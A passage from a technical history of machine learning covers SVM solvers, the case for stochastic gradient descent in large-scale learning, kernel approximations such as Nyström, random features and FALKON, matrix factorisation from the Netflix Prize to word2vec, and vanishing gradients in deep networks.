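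Platt's algorithm, sequential minimal optimisation (SMO), uses the smallest possible subset, which is two examples. One would be too few, because the constraint Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 fixes any single multiplier once the others are known. With two, the problem has one free variable, and a formula gives the answer. If Eᵢ is the current output for example i minus its label, and kᵢⱼ is the kernel between examples i and j, the new value of the second multiplier is

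α₂ + y₂(E₁ − E₂) / (k₁₁ + k₂₂ − 2k₁₂).

SMO clips the new value of α₂ so that both multipliers stay between 0 and C, then adjusts α₁ to restore the constraint. To choose each pair, it picks an example that violates its optimality condition and another whose error is very different. It repeats the update with new pairs until no example violates its condition by more than about 0.001.

SMO solves the earlier XOR problem in one step. All four multipliers start at zero, so every output is zero. The point (1, 1) has label +1 and error −1, and the point (1, −1) has label −1 and error +1. Under the kernel (x·x′)², each point has similarity 4 with itself and 0 with the other, so the denominator of the update is 8. The second multiplier becomes (−1)(−1 − 1)/8 = ¼, and the first must equal it. The resulting classifier is ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²] = x₁x₂, which is correct for all four points, and SMO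 finds it without changing the multipliers of the other two.

Each step uses only two rows of the kernel matrix, so memory grows in proportion to n. *Making Large-Scale SVM Learning Practical* (Joachims, 1998) described a similar solver, SVMlight, which also saves work by caching recently used rows and setting aside examples whose multipliers seem to have settled at 0 or C. It checks those examples again at the end.

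These solvers made MNIST manageable. On a 266 MHz Pentium II, Platt trained a classifier to separate the digit 8 from the other digits in 5.4 hours with SMO, compared with 9.2 hours with chunking. But training time still grew much faster than the number of examples, n. When Joachims trained SVMlight on census records to predict which households earned more than $50,000, it took 8 seconds on 1,605 examples and 3,850 seconds on 32,562, almost 500 times as long for about 20 times the data. Across his four datasets, training time grew roughly as n^1.7 to n^2.1.

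Better programming could not have made training much faster. Joachims also measured the time needed to compute each support vector's row of the matrix just once, and on the largest census sample this took 1,796 seconds, nearly half the total training time. Bottou and Lin explain why in *Support Vector Machine Solvers*. With S support vectors, just checking that a solution is optimal takes about n × S operations. Finding the multipliers that lie strictly between 0 and C means solving a system of linear equations, which takes time that grows as the cube of the number of those multipliers. If S grows in proportion to n, the total number of operations grows at least as n² when C is small and as n³ when C is large.

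### Noisy labels and the number of support vectors

In 2003, Steinwart proved in *Sparseness of Support Vector Machines* that the number of support vectors, S, usually grows in proportion to the number of training examples, n. For the ordinary soft-margin SVM with a Gaussian kernel, the fraction of training examples that become support vectors tends to twice the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. The proof assumes that the penalty weakens slowly enough as n grows and that the inputs are spread out smoothly. If the Bayes risk is 10%, a million training examples will produce about 200,000 support vectors, and each prediction will need about 200,000 kernel evaluations.

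Bottou and Lin explain the factor of two informally. Every misclassified training example is a support vector, but a classifier built mainly from such examples would be oriented the wrong way, so about as many correctly classified examples must also be support vectors to correct it.

The census data are consistent with this. The share of support vectors fell from 43% at 1,605 examples to 36% at 32,562. Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* reported an SVM error rate of 15.1% on these data, so the limit should be about 30% or lower. With cleaner labels the share can be much smaller. In a collection of web pages that Joachims also used, it fell from 17% to 6% as the sample grew to about 50,000. Steinwart showed that, for one variant of the SVM, the share tends to zero if the labels contain no noise. With the squared loss, nearly every example becomes a support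 vector, so kernel ridge regression gets no such saving.

The Bell Labs digits were a favourable case for SVMs because they contained little noise, and a person can read almost all of them. Data on who clicks on an advertisement, for example, is far noisier.

### When time runs out before the data

SVM solvers stop before they reach the exact optimum. Joachims found that a tighter tolerance than 0.001 made training considerably longer without improving the predictions on his tasks. Léon Bottou, then at the electronics company NEC, and Olivier Bousquet of Google turned this kind of observation into a theory in 2007. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide a trained function's excess error, meaning its error on new data minus the lowest achievable, into three parts:

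- The approximation error arises because the best function in the chosen family is usually not the best function of all.
- The estimation error arises because the learner minimises the loss on n examples instead of on all the cases that might turn up.
- The optimisation error arises because the algorithm stops within some tolerance ρ of the lowest training loss.

A larger family of functions reduces the approximation error but increases the estimation error. More examples reduce the estimation error but take longer to process. A looser tolerance saves time but increases the optimisation error. The user chooses the family, the number of examples and the tolerance to minimise the sum of the three errors within the limits of the available data and computing time.

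A learning problem is small-scale if it is limited by the number of examples, and large-scale if it is limited by computing time. In a small-scale problem, the user can keep optimising until the optimisation error is negligible, and the classical theory applies. No fixed number of examples separates the two, so half a million examples could be a large-scale problem for a kernel SVM and a small-scale one for a linear classifier on the same computer.

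Bottou and Bousquet then compared four algorithms on a linear model with d weights and a convex loss. The second-order algorithms also use the curvature of the loss, which the analysis assumes is known in advance. The table omits constant factors.

| Algorithm | Time per step | Steps to reach tolerance ρ | Time to bring the excess error down to about ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | nd | κ log(1/ρ) | d²κ log²(1/ε) / ε^(1/α) |
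| Second-order gradient descent | d² + nd | log log(1/ρ) | d² log(1/ε) log log(1/ε) / ε^(1/α) |
| SGD | d | νκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ε |
| Second-order SGD | d² | ν/ρ | d²ν/ε |

As before, κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and ν measures how much the gradient varies between examples. The estimation error falls roughly as (d/n)^α, where α is between ½ and 1. The last column ignores the approximation error because the family of functions is fixed.

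SGD is a very poor optimiser by the measure in the third column, because halving ρ doubles the number of steps it needs, while gradient descent needs only a few more. But each step of gradient descent must process all n examples, and reaching an excess error of ε takes at least about d/ε^(1/α) examples. SGD's running time does not depend on n. If α is ½, halving ε makes gradient descent take more than four times as long and SGD only twice as long.

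Suppose the model has 100 weights, the estimation error is 100/n, κ and ν are both 10, and there is time to compute a million gradients, each on one example. Gradient descent takes about 70 passes over its data to reduce the optimisation error to 0.001, so it can use only about 14,000 examples, and its excess error is about 0.007 + 0.001 = 0.008. SGD uses a million different examples once each. Its estimation error is 0.0001, and by the formula in the table its optimisation error is about 0.001, for a total of 0.0011. Although SGD is the worse optimiser, its excess error is about a seventh of gradient descent's because it uses 70 times as much data.

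Bottou and Bousquet acknowledge that the constants matter. If ν were 100 in this example, which is possible for a model with 100 weights, the optimisation error of SGD would be 0.01 and gradient descent would do better. The formulas are also upper bounds for large problems and assume a convex loss, so they prove nothing about neural networks. But the analysis removed an objection to training networks with SGD. Its slow convergence had looked like a weakness compared with the precise solvers for SVMs, and the analysis showed that precision could be a poor use of time. The paper won an award in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ukhanova (2018), in *The NeurIPS 2018 Test of Time Award*, wrote that SGD was by then used in nearly all deep learning, but that its effect on how well deep networks generalise was still poorly understood.

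### Linear support vector machines

The analysis applied directly to linear SVMs, which are convex and need no kernel matrix. A linear SVM without the constant b minimises (λ/2)‖w‖² plus the average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), which is the amount by which an example violates the margin. One step of SGD works as follows:

1. Draw a training example (x, y) at random.
2. Multiply w by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate.
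3. If y(w·x) was below 1 before the step, add ηyx to w.

The time per step depends only on the number of nonzero inputs, and the trained classifier is a single vector w. In 2007 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Yoram Singer and Nathan Srebro published a well-known version called Pegasos.

Even without SGD, linear SVMs were much faster to train than kernel SVMs. On 11,221 census records, Platt's SMO algorithm trained a linear SVM in 14 seconds and one with a Gaussian kernel in 442 seconds. SGD loses most of its speed advantage when combined with a kernel, because w is then a weighted sum over stored examples and each step must evaluate the kernel on all of them. The number of stored examples grows with the training set size n, so even one pass takes about n² kernel evaluations.

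But a linear SVM, like a perceptron, can't learn XOR. The other two shortcuts replace the kernel with a moderate number of explicit features, then apply a fast linear method to them.

### The Nyström method

The Nyström method, which Christopher Williams and Matthias Seeger applied to kernel machines in 2000, replaces the weighted sum over all n training examples with a sum over only M of them, called centres:

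1. Draw M centres at random from the training examples.
2. Compute the n-by-M matrix A of similarities between all the examples and the centres, and the M-by-M matrix B of similarities among the centres.
3. Solve (AᵀA + λB) a = Aᵀy for the M coefficients.
4. Predict with f(x) = Σ aⱼ k(x, cⱼ), where c₁, …, c_M are the centres.

All n examples still affect the fit, because each contributes a row of A and an output. In the earlier three-point problem, with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and λ = 0.1, suppose the only centre is x = 1. Then AᵀA is 0.6065² + 1 + 0.6065² = 1.736, B is 1, and Aᵀy is 1, so the coefficient is 1/1.836, or 0.54. The prediction at x = 1 is 0.54, compared with 0.80 from the exact method. At x = 0 it is 0.33 instead of 0.10, because a single bump of this width can't be high at x = 1 and near zero at x = 0.

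With a million examples and 10,000 centres, the method computes 10 billion similarities instead of a trillion. It can build AᵀA from blocks of rows without storing all of A, and each M-by-M matrix takes 0.8 GB, compared with 8 TB for the full kernel matrix. The arithmetic falls from about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations to about 10¹⁴.

### Random features

Random features began as an attempt to compare kernel SVMs with deep networks. In a 2017 speech likening machine learning to alchemy, Ali Rahimi recalled that people at the 2006 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) had wondered how the new deep networks would fare against kernel SVMs. Kernel SVMs were hard to train on large datasets, so he and Benjamin Recht worked out a way to do it. They then found no deep-learning code or dataset they could use for the comparison, and their paper compared random features with other kernel methods instead.

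The method rests on Bochner's theorem, a classical result about kernels that depend only on the difference x − x′. Such a kernel, if continuous and scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, is valid exactly when it is an average of cosine waves, cos(ω·(x − x′)), over some probability distribution of the frequency vector ω. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), that distribution is the standard normal. An average over a distribution can be estimated by sampling:

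1. Draw D frequency vectors ω₁, …, ω_D from the kernel's distribution.
2. Replace each input x with the 2D features cos(ωⱼ·x) and sin(ωⱼ·x), all divided by √D.
3. Train a linear method, such as ridge regression, on these features.

Since cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the inner product of two transformed inputs is

z(x)·z(x′) = (1/D) Σ cos(ωⱼ·(x − x′)),

which is the sample average that we want. For x = 0 and x′ = 1 the true kernel value is 0.61. If three draws of ω happen to be 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, the cosines are 0.88, 0.36 and 0.96, and their average is 0.73. More draws bring it closer.

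For any one pair of inputs, the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2). About 3,000 frequencies are enough for an error below 0.05 with 95% probability. Rahimi and Recht also bounded the largest error over all pairs of inputs in a region of diameter R:

Pr(largest error ≥ ε) ≤ 2⁸ (σR/ε)² exp(−Dε²/(4(d + 2))),

where d is the number of inputs and σ² is the average squared length of ω. The sample size n does not appear. The bound is very cautious, though. With ten inputs, a region of diameter 10 and a Gaussian kernel, it asks for about 96,000 frequencies to keep every error below 0.1 with 95% probability. The experiments in the paper used 5,000 or fewer.

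An equivalent version uses a single feature per frequency, √2 cos(ω·x + b), where b is a random phase. The predictor is then a two-layer network with cosine units, fixed random inner weights and trained outer weights. Fixing the inner weights makes training convex but gives up feature learning. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008) extended the idea to almost any random nonlinear function, even when the user has no particular kernel in mind.

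Random cosines made training much faster. On 32,000 census records, Rahimi and Recht used them to train ridge regression in 9 seconds, with an error rate of 14.9%, while SVMlight took 7 minutes and got 15.1%. The hardest test was Forest Cover, a set of 522,000 descriptions of patches of forest. The exact SVM took 44 hours and had an error rate of 2.2%, while random cosines took 71 minutes but had an error rate of 11.6%.

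They explained that tasks like this one depend on remembering many individual examples, and smooth waves are poorly suited to this. Their other type of random feature, which did better, lays randomly sized and shifted grids over the input space and records which cell each input falls into. The probability that two inputs share a cell equals their kernel value. This approximates kernels such as exp(−|x − x′|), but not the Gaussian. With 50 grids it matched the exact SVM's 2.2% error in 25 minutes. On the same data, doubling the number of training examples cut the error by up to 40%, so a method that could process more data could be much more accurate.

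### Keeping the optimal rate with fewer features

An approximate kernel might still reduce accuracy. The 2008 analysis bounds the excess error by a multiple of 1/√n + 1/√M, where n is the number of training examples and M is the number of random features. For this bound to match the 1/√n rate of an exact kernel method, M must be about as large as n, which eliminates the computational saving. For years, theory therefore suggested that users had to give up accuracy to gain speed.

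Rudi and Rosasco (2016), in *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features*, proved that about √n log n random features are enough for ridge regression to reach an excess error of order 1/√n, which matches exact kernel ridge regression and is the minimax rate in their setting. They assume bounded outputs, bounded features and a best function that belongs to the kernel's function space. An earlier paper by Rudi, Raffaello Camoriano and Rosasco had shown the same for about √n log n Nyström centres.

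Fewer features suffice because accurate prediction doesn't require approximating the kernel accurately everywhere. The penalty λ suppresses most directions in feature space, leaving at most about 1/λ that affect predictions much. When the loss is averaged over the examples, the right penalty here is 1/√n, so the features need to capture at most about √n directions.

On easier problems, where the exact method's error falls faster than 1/√n, random features may lose some of this advantage. When the error falls as n^(−2/3), for example, matching it takes about n^(2/3) random features, ignoring constants and logarithms, but only about n^(1/3) Nyström centres. For a million examples, that is 10,000 features or 100 centres. Rudi and Rosasco suggest that random features do worse because they are drawn independently of the data, whereas Nyström centres are chosen from it.

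With √n centres, forming the matrix AᵀA still takes about n² operations. *FALKON* (Rudi, Carratino and Rosasco, 2017) also avoids this step by solving the Nyström equations iteratively. A simple iterative solver would need about √n steps because the equations have a large κ. FALKON first changes variables to make κ small, a technique called preconditioning, and then needs only about log n steps. The ideal change of variables would require AᵀA, but (n/M)B² is a good substitute for it because the centres are a random sample of the dataset. The table shows how the computational requirements grow for methods that achieve the 1/√n rate, ignoring constants and logarithms.

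| Method | Training time | Memory | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact kernel method, solved directly | n³ | n² | n |
| Kernel method trained by SGD | n² | n | n |
| Nyström or random features, solved directly | n² | n | √n |
| FALKON | n√n | n | √n |

For a million examples, a method that scales as n³ needs on the order of 10¹⁸ operations, while one that scales as n√n needs on the order of 10⁹. The faster method keeps the statistical guarantee, and its training problem is still convex.

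The constants in the proof, however, are large. With a Gaussian kernel, the theorem requires at least 75√n log(48n/δ) centres, where n is the number of examples and δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a million examples and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.5 million centres, more than there are examples. The requirement drops below n only at around 2.6 million examples. Far fewer centres worked in practice. Rudi and colleagues used 10,000 for 5 million particle-physics records and trained in four minutes on one machine with a graphics card. The guarantee also covers only the gap to exact kernel ridge regression, so it doesn't help if a fixed kernel suits the data badly. The FALKON paper also came late, five years after AlexNet.

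## Matrix factorisation moves from exact solutions to gradient descent, 2006 to 2026

Users of matrix-based estimators turned to SGD at about the same time as users of linear SVMs, and a competition sped up the change. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered a million dollars to whoever could first predict users' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system.

### The Netflix Prize

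The training data formed a table with 480,189 rows for users and 17,770 columns for films, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012). Only 100,480,507 of its 8.5 billion cells held a rating, from one to five stars, so about 99% of the table was empty. Netflix withheld further ratings and scored each contest entry by the root mean squared error (RMSE), in stars, of its predictions for them.

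Most successful entries assumed that the full table had at least approximately low rank. A table of rank r can be built from a list of r numbers for each user and each film, where each rating is the inner product of the user's list and the film's list. The first number might measure how much action a film contains in the film's list and how much a user likes action in the user's list, although nobody labels the numbers. With 40 numbers per list, there are about 20 million numbers to learn.

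If no ratings were missing, the singular value decomposition (SVD) would find the best lists. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each scaled by a positive number called a singular value. Keeping the r largest terms gives the smallest squared error possible for a matrix of rank r. But the ordinary SVD is undefined when entries are missing (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*). Earlier systems filled the gaps with guesses, which made the data much larger and could distort it.

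### Completing a matrix by convex optimisation

An alternative is to find the lowest-rank matrix that agrees with all the known entries, but this problem is NP-hard. In *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, Candès and Recht (2008) analysed a convex substitute that Maryam Fazel had introduced. It minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, instead of the rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values.

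Suppose one user gives two films 4 stars each, and a second user gives the first film 2 stars. The only rank-one completion sets the missing rating to 2, making the second user's ratings half the first user's. The nuclear norm is also smallest at exactly 2, where it is 6.32, compared with 6.71 at 1 and 7.28 at 3. Now suppose the first user's ratings are 1 and 2, and the second user's rating of the first film is still 2. The rank-one completion is now 4, but the nuclear norm is smallest at 1, so the convex problem is still easy to solve but no longer gives the matrix of lowest rank.

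Candès and Recht proved that this rarely happens with large matrices if enough entries are known. For an n-by-n matrix of rank r, minimising the nuclear norm recovers every missing entry exactly, with high probability, from about n^1.2 × r log n known entries, ignoring a constant factor. They assume that:

- the matrix has rank exactly r, which can be at most about n^0.2, and the known entries contain no errors
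- the known entries are a uniformly random sample
- the matrix is incoherent, meaning that its content is spread over many rows and columns.

Without the last condition, the matrix could be zero everywhere except for a 1 in one corner. A random sample of 90% of its entries would still have a 10% chance of containing only zeros.

*The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) reduced the requirement to nr times a power of log n, close to the minimum for any method of about nr log n. Netflix had released 100 million ratings from 480,189 users. If we ignore the constants, a rank-10 matrix with that many users would need about 860 million ratings under the first theorem and at least about 63 million under any method.

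The Netflix ratings did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. People choose which films to watch, so almost half the users had rated *Miss Congeniality* while one film had only three ratings. The ratings were also noisy. The theorem therefore made the approach look reasonable but did not guarantee that it would work on the Netflix data.

The standard software could not have handled the table either. Candès and Recht used SDPT3, a general solver for convex problems of this type. It solves a huge system of linear equations at every step, and Cai, Candès and Shen (2008) reported in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion* that it could handle matrices only up to about 100 by 100. Just storing the completed Netflix table would have taken 68 GB at 8 bytes per entry, when a good desktop computer had 2 or 3 GB of memory.

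Cai and his co-authors showed that a specialised convex solver could do far better. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Subtract a fixed threshold from each singular value of a working matrix, dropping those that fall below zero. The result is the current estimate.
2. Compare the estimate with the known entries, and add a multiple of the errors to the working matrix at those positions.

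The working matrix is zero wherever an entry is unknown, and the estimate usually has low rank, so neither takes much memory. The algorithm completed a 30,000-by-30,000 matrix in 17 minutes on a desktop computer with 3 GB of memory. The Netflix table is only about nine times as large. Cai and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges, but they could not prove that the estimates always keep a low rank, so the memory saving was not guaranteed. Their paper appeared almost two years after the competition began, and by then most competitors were using a simpler method.

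### Simon Funk's method

In December 2006 a competitor who called himself Simon Funk published his method on his blog. His real name was Brandyn Webb. He kept the two lists of numbers but fitted them by SGD, using only the known ratings. Let p be a user's list, q a film's list and r the user's rating of the film. The error is e = r − p·q. For each rating in turn, the algorithm makes two updates, both computed from the old values:

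q ← q + γ(e p − λ q)

p ← p + γ(e q − λ p)

Here γ is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the penalty, as in ridge regression. Koren and his co-authors give the rule in this form, but Funk fitted one pair of numbers at a time, moving to the next pair once the first had settled.

For example, suppose the user's list is p = (1.2, 0.5), the film's list is q = (1.5, 0.8), and γ and λ are both 0.1. The prediction is 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2. If the user gave the film 4 stars, the error is 1.8. The film's list becomes (1.70, 0.88) and the user's list becomes (1.46, 0.64). The new prediction is 3.04, so one step removes almost half the error. The step doesn't change the numbers for any other user or film.

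With 40 numbers per list, a step takes about 500 arithmetic operations, however large the table is. One pass through all 100 million ratings takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations, or ten seconds on the 2005 desktop computer described earlier, not counting delays in fetching data. The 20 million numbers take up 160 MB.

Funk had worked out the method earlier for filtering spam, among other things. In *Interview with Simon Funk* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2007), he said he had expected it only to match Netflix's own system. It reduced the RMSE by 6.3%, almost two-thirds of the improvement needed for the prize. The scores below are for the half of the withheld ratings that Netflix used for its public leaderboard.

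| Method | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Each film's average rating | 1.0540 |
| Netflix's own system, Cinematch | 0.9514 |
| Simon Funk | 0.8914 |
| Neural networks and factorisation combined (University of Toronto) | 0.8787 |
| Best entry, 2007 | 0.8712 |
| Best entry, 2008 | 0.8616 |
| Winning entry, 2009 | 0.8554 |

The entries that led in 2007 and 2008 combined more than a hundred sets of predictions, most of them from variants of factorisation. An important refinement let users' tastes and films' popularity change over time. With SGD this only required adding terms to the prediction and differentiating them, whereas the SVD cannot include such terms.

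Alternating least squares is another way to fit the lists. It holds the films' lists fixed and solves exactly for each user's best list, which is a small ridge regression, then holds the users' lists fixed and does the same for each film. It repeats these two steps in turn. Koren and colleagues found SGD generally easier and faster, but preferred alternating least squares when many processors were available or when the data recorded behaviour, such as purchases, for every user and item.

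The Toronto team, which included Hinton, used neural networks in the Netflix Prize. Its restricted Boltzmann machines had one visible and one hidden layer, with hidden units that take random values. They did not beat well-tuned combinations of factorisation models, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Netflix Prize* course notes, but they made different mistakes, so averaging the two kinds of prediction gave better results than either alone. Netflix adopted variants of both methods but never used the full winning system, because the extra accuracy was not worth the effort.

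### Matrix completion without bad local minima

Funk's method lacked the computational guarantee of the convex approach. Suppose there is one rating, equal to 1, and each list has one number, p in one and q in the other. The loss is (1 − pq)², which is zero at p = q = 1 and at p = q = −1. Halfway between them, at p = q = 0, the loss is 1, so the problem is not convex. The slope there is also zero, so gradient descent started at that point would not move.

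In practice, the starting point hardly mattered. Feuerverger and colleagues fitted the Netflix data from several different ones and seldom reached a very poor solution. The results varied slightly, about as much as they did with different choices of penalty.

Ge, Lee and Ma published an explanation ten years after the competition began, in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* (2016). They studied a symmetric d-by-d matrix M = ZZᵀ, where Z has r columns. The learner looks for a matrix X of the same shape as Z by minimising the squared errors of XXᵀ on the known entries of M, plus a penalty on any row of X that becomes too large. Ge, Lee and Ma proved that every local minimum of this loss recovers M exactly.

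We can see why by taking r = 1 and supposing that every entry is known. Then M = zzᵀ for some vector z, which we can scale to have length 1, and the loss is ½‖zzᵀ − xxᵀ‖². Its gradient is zero only if

(x·z) z = ‖x‖² x.

This leaves x = z, x = −z and x = 0. The first two reproduce M. The gradient is zero at x = 0, but moving a short distance t towards z reduces the loss from ½ to ½(1 − t²)², so this point is a saddle rather than a local minimum.

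If each entry of a matrix is known with probability p, a sum over the known entries is close to p times the sum over all entries. Ge and his co-authors found a proof for the complete matrix that uses only sums that can be approximated this way. The proof therefore also works for the incomplete matrix, with small errors that a further argument removes.

The theorem requires M to be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Each entry must be known independently with the same probability, which can be as low as 1/d times a polynomial in r, log d and two constants. One constant limits how large any row of Z can be relative to the others, and the other is the ratio of Z's largest singular value to its smallest. Under these conditions, SGD reaches a solution in polynomial time from any starting point. A version of the result allows noise as large as the entries, if enough entries are known.

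Netflix's table is not symmetric, and Ge and colleagues describe the asymmetric case as harder. Ge, Chi Jin and Yi Zheng extended the result to asymmetric matrices in 2017, but they still assumed that the known entries were a random sample. Without that assumption, the result can fail. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) constructs examples with specially chosen patterns of known entries, in which the correct completion is unique but the number of bad local minima grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. A 100-by-100 matrix of rank one can have at least 2⁹⁸ − 1 of them, counting solutions that differ only in sign as one.

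Matrix completion thus partly regained its computational guarantee, for idealised data much like that in the convex theorem. Deep networks have more complicated losses, and theorists later proved guarantees for them under different assumptions.

### Word vectors

Language researchers had long used matrices to represent the meanings of words. They counted how often each word appeared near every other word, then used an SVD to compress the table to a few hundred numbers per word. Words that occurred in similar contexts got similar lists of numbers, or vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which was based on earlier neural networks for language and learns such vectors by SGD.

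The most popular version of word2vec gives each word a vector w and each context word a vector c. For each pair that occurs together in a text, it increases the inner product w·c, and it also draws k context words at random and reduces their inner products with w.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that this is matrix factorisation. Let N(w, c) be the number of times the pair occurs, N(w) and N(c) the totals for the word and the context, and N the number of pairs in the text. Write x for w·c and σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The part of the objective that depends on this pair is

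N(w, c) log σ(x) + k (N(w)N(c)/N) log σ(−x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = log [N(w, c) N / (N(w)N(c))] − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), the log of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. Computational linguists had used it in their matrices for years. If a text has a million word-context pairs, and a word occurs in 1,000 of them and a context in 2,000, the two would occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 40 times, the PMI is log 20, or 3.0. With k = 5, word2vec's target for the inner product is log 20 − log 5 = log 4, or 1.4.

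The derivation assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every inner product to take its ideal value independently. In practice they have far fewer, so word2vec can only approximate these values, and its objective gives more weight to frequent pairs. The SVD weights every cell equally, and finding the best weighted factorisation exactly is computationally hard.

Levy and Goldberg compared word2vec with the SVD on the 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. With 189,533 different words and as many contexts, the full matrix would have 36 billion cells, and the PMI is minus infinity for every pair that never occurs. They therefore replaced negative values of the shifted PMI with zero before applying the SVD. With 1,000 numbers per word and k = 5, word2vec came within 7% of the best value of its objective, while the SVD was 95% away. Yet the SVD's vectors worked at least as well for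 judging which words have similar meanings. Word2vec did better on analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", and Levy and Goldberg tentatively attributed this to the weighting.

In this case, word2vec did better than the SVD because SGD could optimise an objective that suited the data better. Computing time does not explain the difference. The SVD needs no learning rate, and it works on a table of counts, so it can handle a larger text than word2vec, which has to process every occurrence separately.

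### Dot products and neural recommenders

Funk's method and word2vec both replaced exact decomposition with SGD, but neither has a nonlinear hidden layer. A more direct challenge to matrix factorisation came in 2017, when Xiangnan He and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product in recommenders with a multilayer neural network. The network takes a user's vector and an item's vector and outputs a score. In principle it can approximate any continuous function, including the dot product, so it seemed that the change could only improve recommendations.

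*Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with a carefully tuned dot product. For each user, the test hides one item the user chose, mixes it with 100 random items, and checks whether the method ranks it in the top ten. The table shows how often each method succeeded on MovieLens film ratings and on data from the image-sharing site Pinterest.

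| Method | MovieLens | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 45.4% | 27.4% |
| Multilayer network combined with a weighted dot product | 70.9% | 87.8% |
| Alternating least squares | 71.1% | 87.6% |
| Dot product trained by SGD | 72.9% | 89.0% |

Rendle and his co-authors did not tune the networks themselves, and they accept that a better set-up or other data might give a different result. But they also found that networks have difficulty learning a dot product. They generated random vectors and trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the vectors' dot products, with noise added. With 128 numbers per vector and 128,000 users, the network's RMSE was still more than 0.02 higher than that of the true dot product. By comparison, competitors working on the Netflix data had taken a year to reduce the best RMSE by 0.01.

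Choosing items is also much faster with dot products than with a multilayer network. A recommender may have a few milliseconds to choose from millions of items. Search methods can find the items with the largest dot products without checking every item, and Rendle and colleagues knew of no equivalent for a multilayer network.

Recommenders can still use a neural network to compute the user's vector from recent behaviour, and then use a dot product to compare it with each item's vector. Many networks that classify images or process language also end with a dot product between a learned representation and a vector for each possible answer. By 2025 Netflix was using a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to learn from the sequence of each member's past choices. In recommendation, SGD first displaced exact decomposition, and networks later took over producing the vectors.

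By the time of the alchemy speech in 2017, networks were also more convenient in practice. In a follow-up to the speech, Rahimi and Recht quoted the Stanford computer scientist Chris Ré as saying that it was easier to train a bidirectional LSTM with attention than to compute the SVD of a large matrix. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward, and a bidirectional one reads the sequence in both directions. Of the two, only the SVD has a computational guarantee, so Ré was presumably talking about how feasible training was with the software and hardware people had.

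## Deep networks become trainable, 1991 to 2015

Until about 2006, recurrent networks and other networks with many layers usually trained badly. Convolutional networks such as LeNet were an exception, but a fully connected network with four or five hidden layers often did worse than one with a single hidden layer. The derivatives reaching the lower layers were often too small to use, which was a simpler problem than the bad local minima that critics worried about.

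### Vanishing gradients

Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, identified this problem in his 1991 diploma thesis. Backpropagation starts at the output and, at each layer, multiplies the derivative by the layer's weights and by the slope of the nonlinear function σ. If each layer multiplies the derivative's size by a gain g, fifty layers multiply it by g⁵⁰.

| Gain per layer | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
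|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |

With a gain of 0.9, the derivatives at the bottom are about 200 times smaller than at the top. With a gain of 0.5, the updates there are too small to change a typical weight stored to seven significant digits. The bottom layers then keep their random starting weights, so the layers above them receive random features. With a gain slightly above 1, the derivatives explode and the updates overshoot.

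The sigmoid, the usual choice of σ at the time, made small gains likely. Its slope is at most ¼, and when its output is 0.95 the slope is below 0.05. In a real layer the gain depends on a whole matrix of weights, but the gradient still vanishes exponentially with depth if the weight matrices are badly scaled or the units are on the flat parts of σ (Fleuret, *Parameter initialization*).

The problem is worst in recurrent networks, because a sequence of 50 items acts like a network of 50 layers. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi showed that reliable memory conflicts with learning in these networks. To remember something despite noise, a network must keep pulling its state back towards the stored value, which requires a gain below 1. But the same gain makes the gradient vanish, so the network can't easily learn what to remember. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks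 for Long-term Dependencies* traces the difficulty to the product of many matrices, one for each time step.

Glorot and Bengio (2010) measured what happens inside deep networks during training in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*. They trained networks to name the one or two shapes in computer-drawn images, with nine possible combinations of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. With sigmoid units, the outputs of the top hidden layer soon fell to nearly zero, where the sigmoid is flat. A network with four hidden layers eventually recovered, but one with five never did and had an error rate of 82.6%.

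They suggested that because the lower layers are random at first, the top layer's outputs carry little information about the answer, and training reduces their influence by pushing them towards zero. This blocks the gradient for a sigmoid. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, is steepest at zero, so the gradient still gets through.

### Pretraining one layer at a time

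The first widely used remedy came in 2006, when Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained deep networks one layer at a time. Their method avoids long chains of derivatives by training each layer to model the outputs of the layer below, and it needs labels only at the end.

Each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, the type of model that the Toronto team used for the Netflix Prize. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, describe the training procedure:

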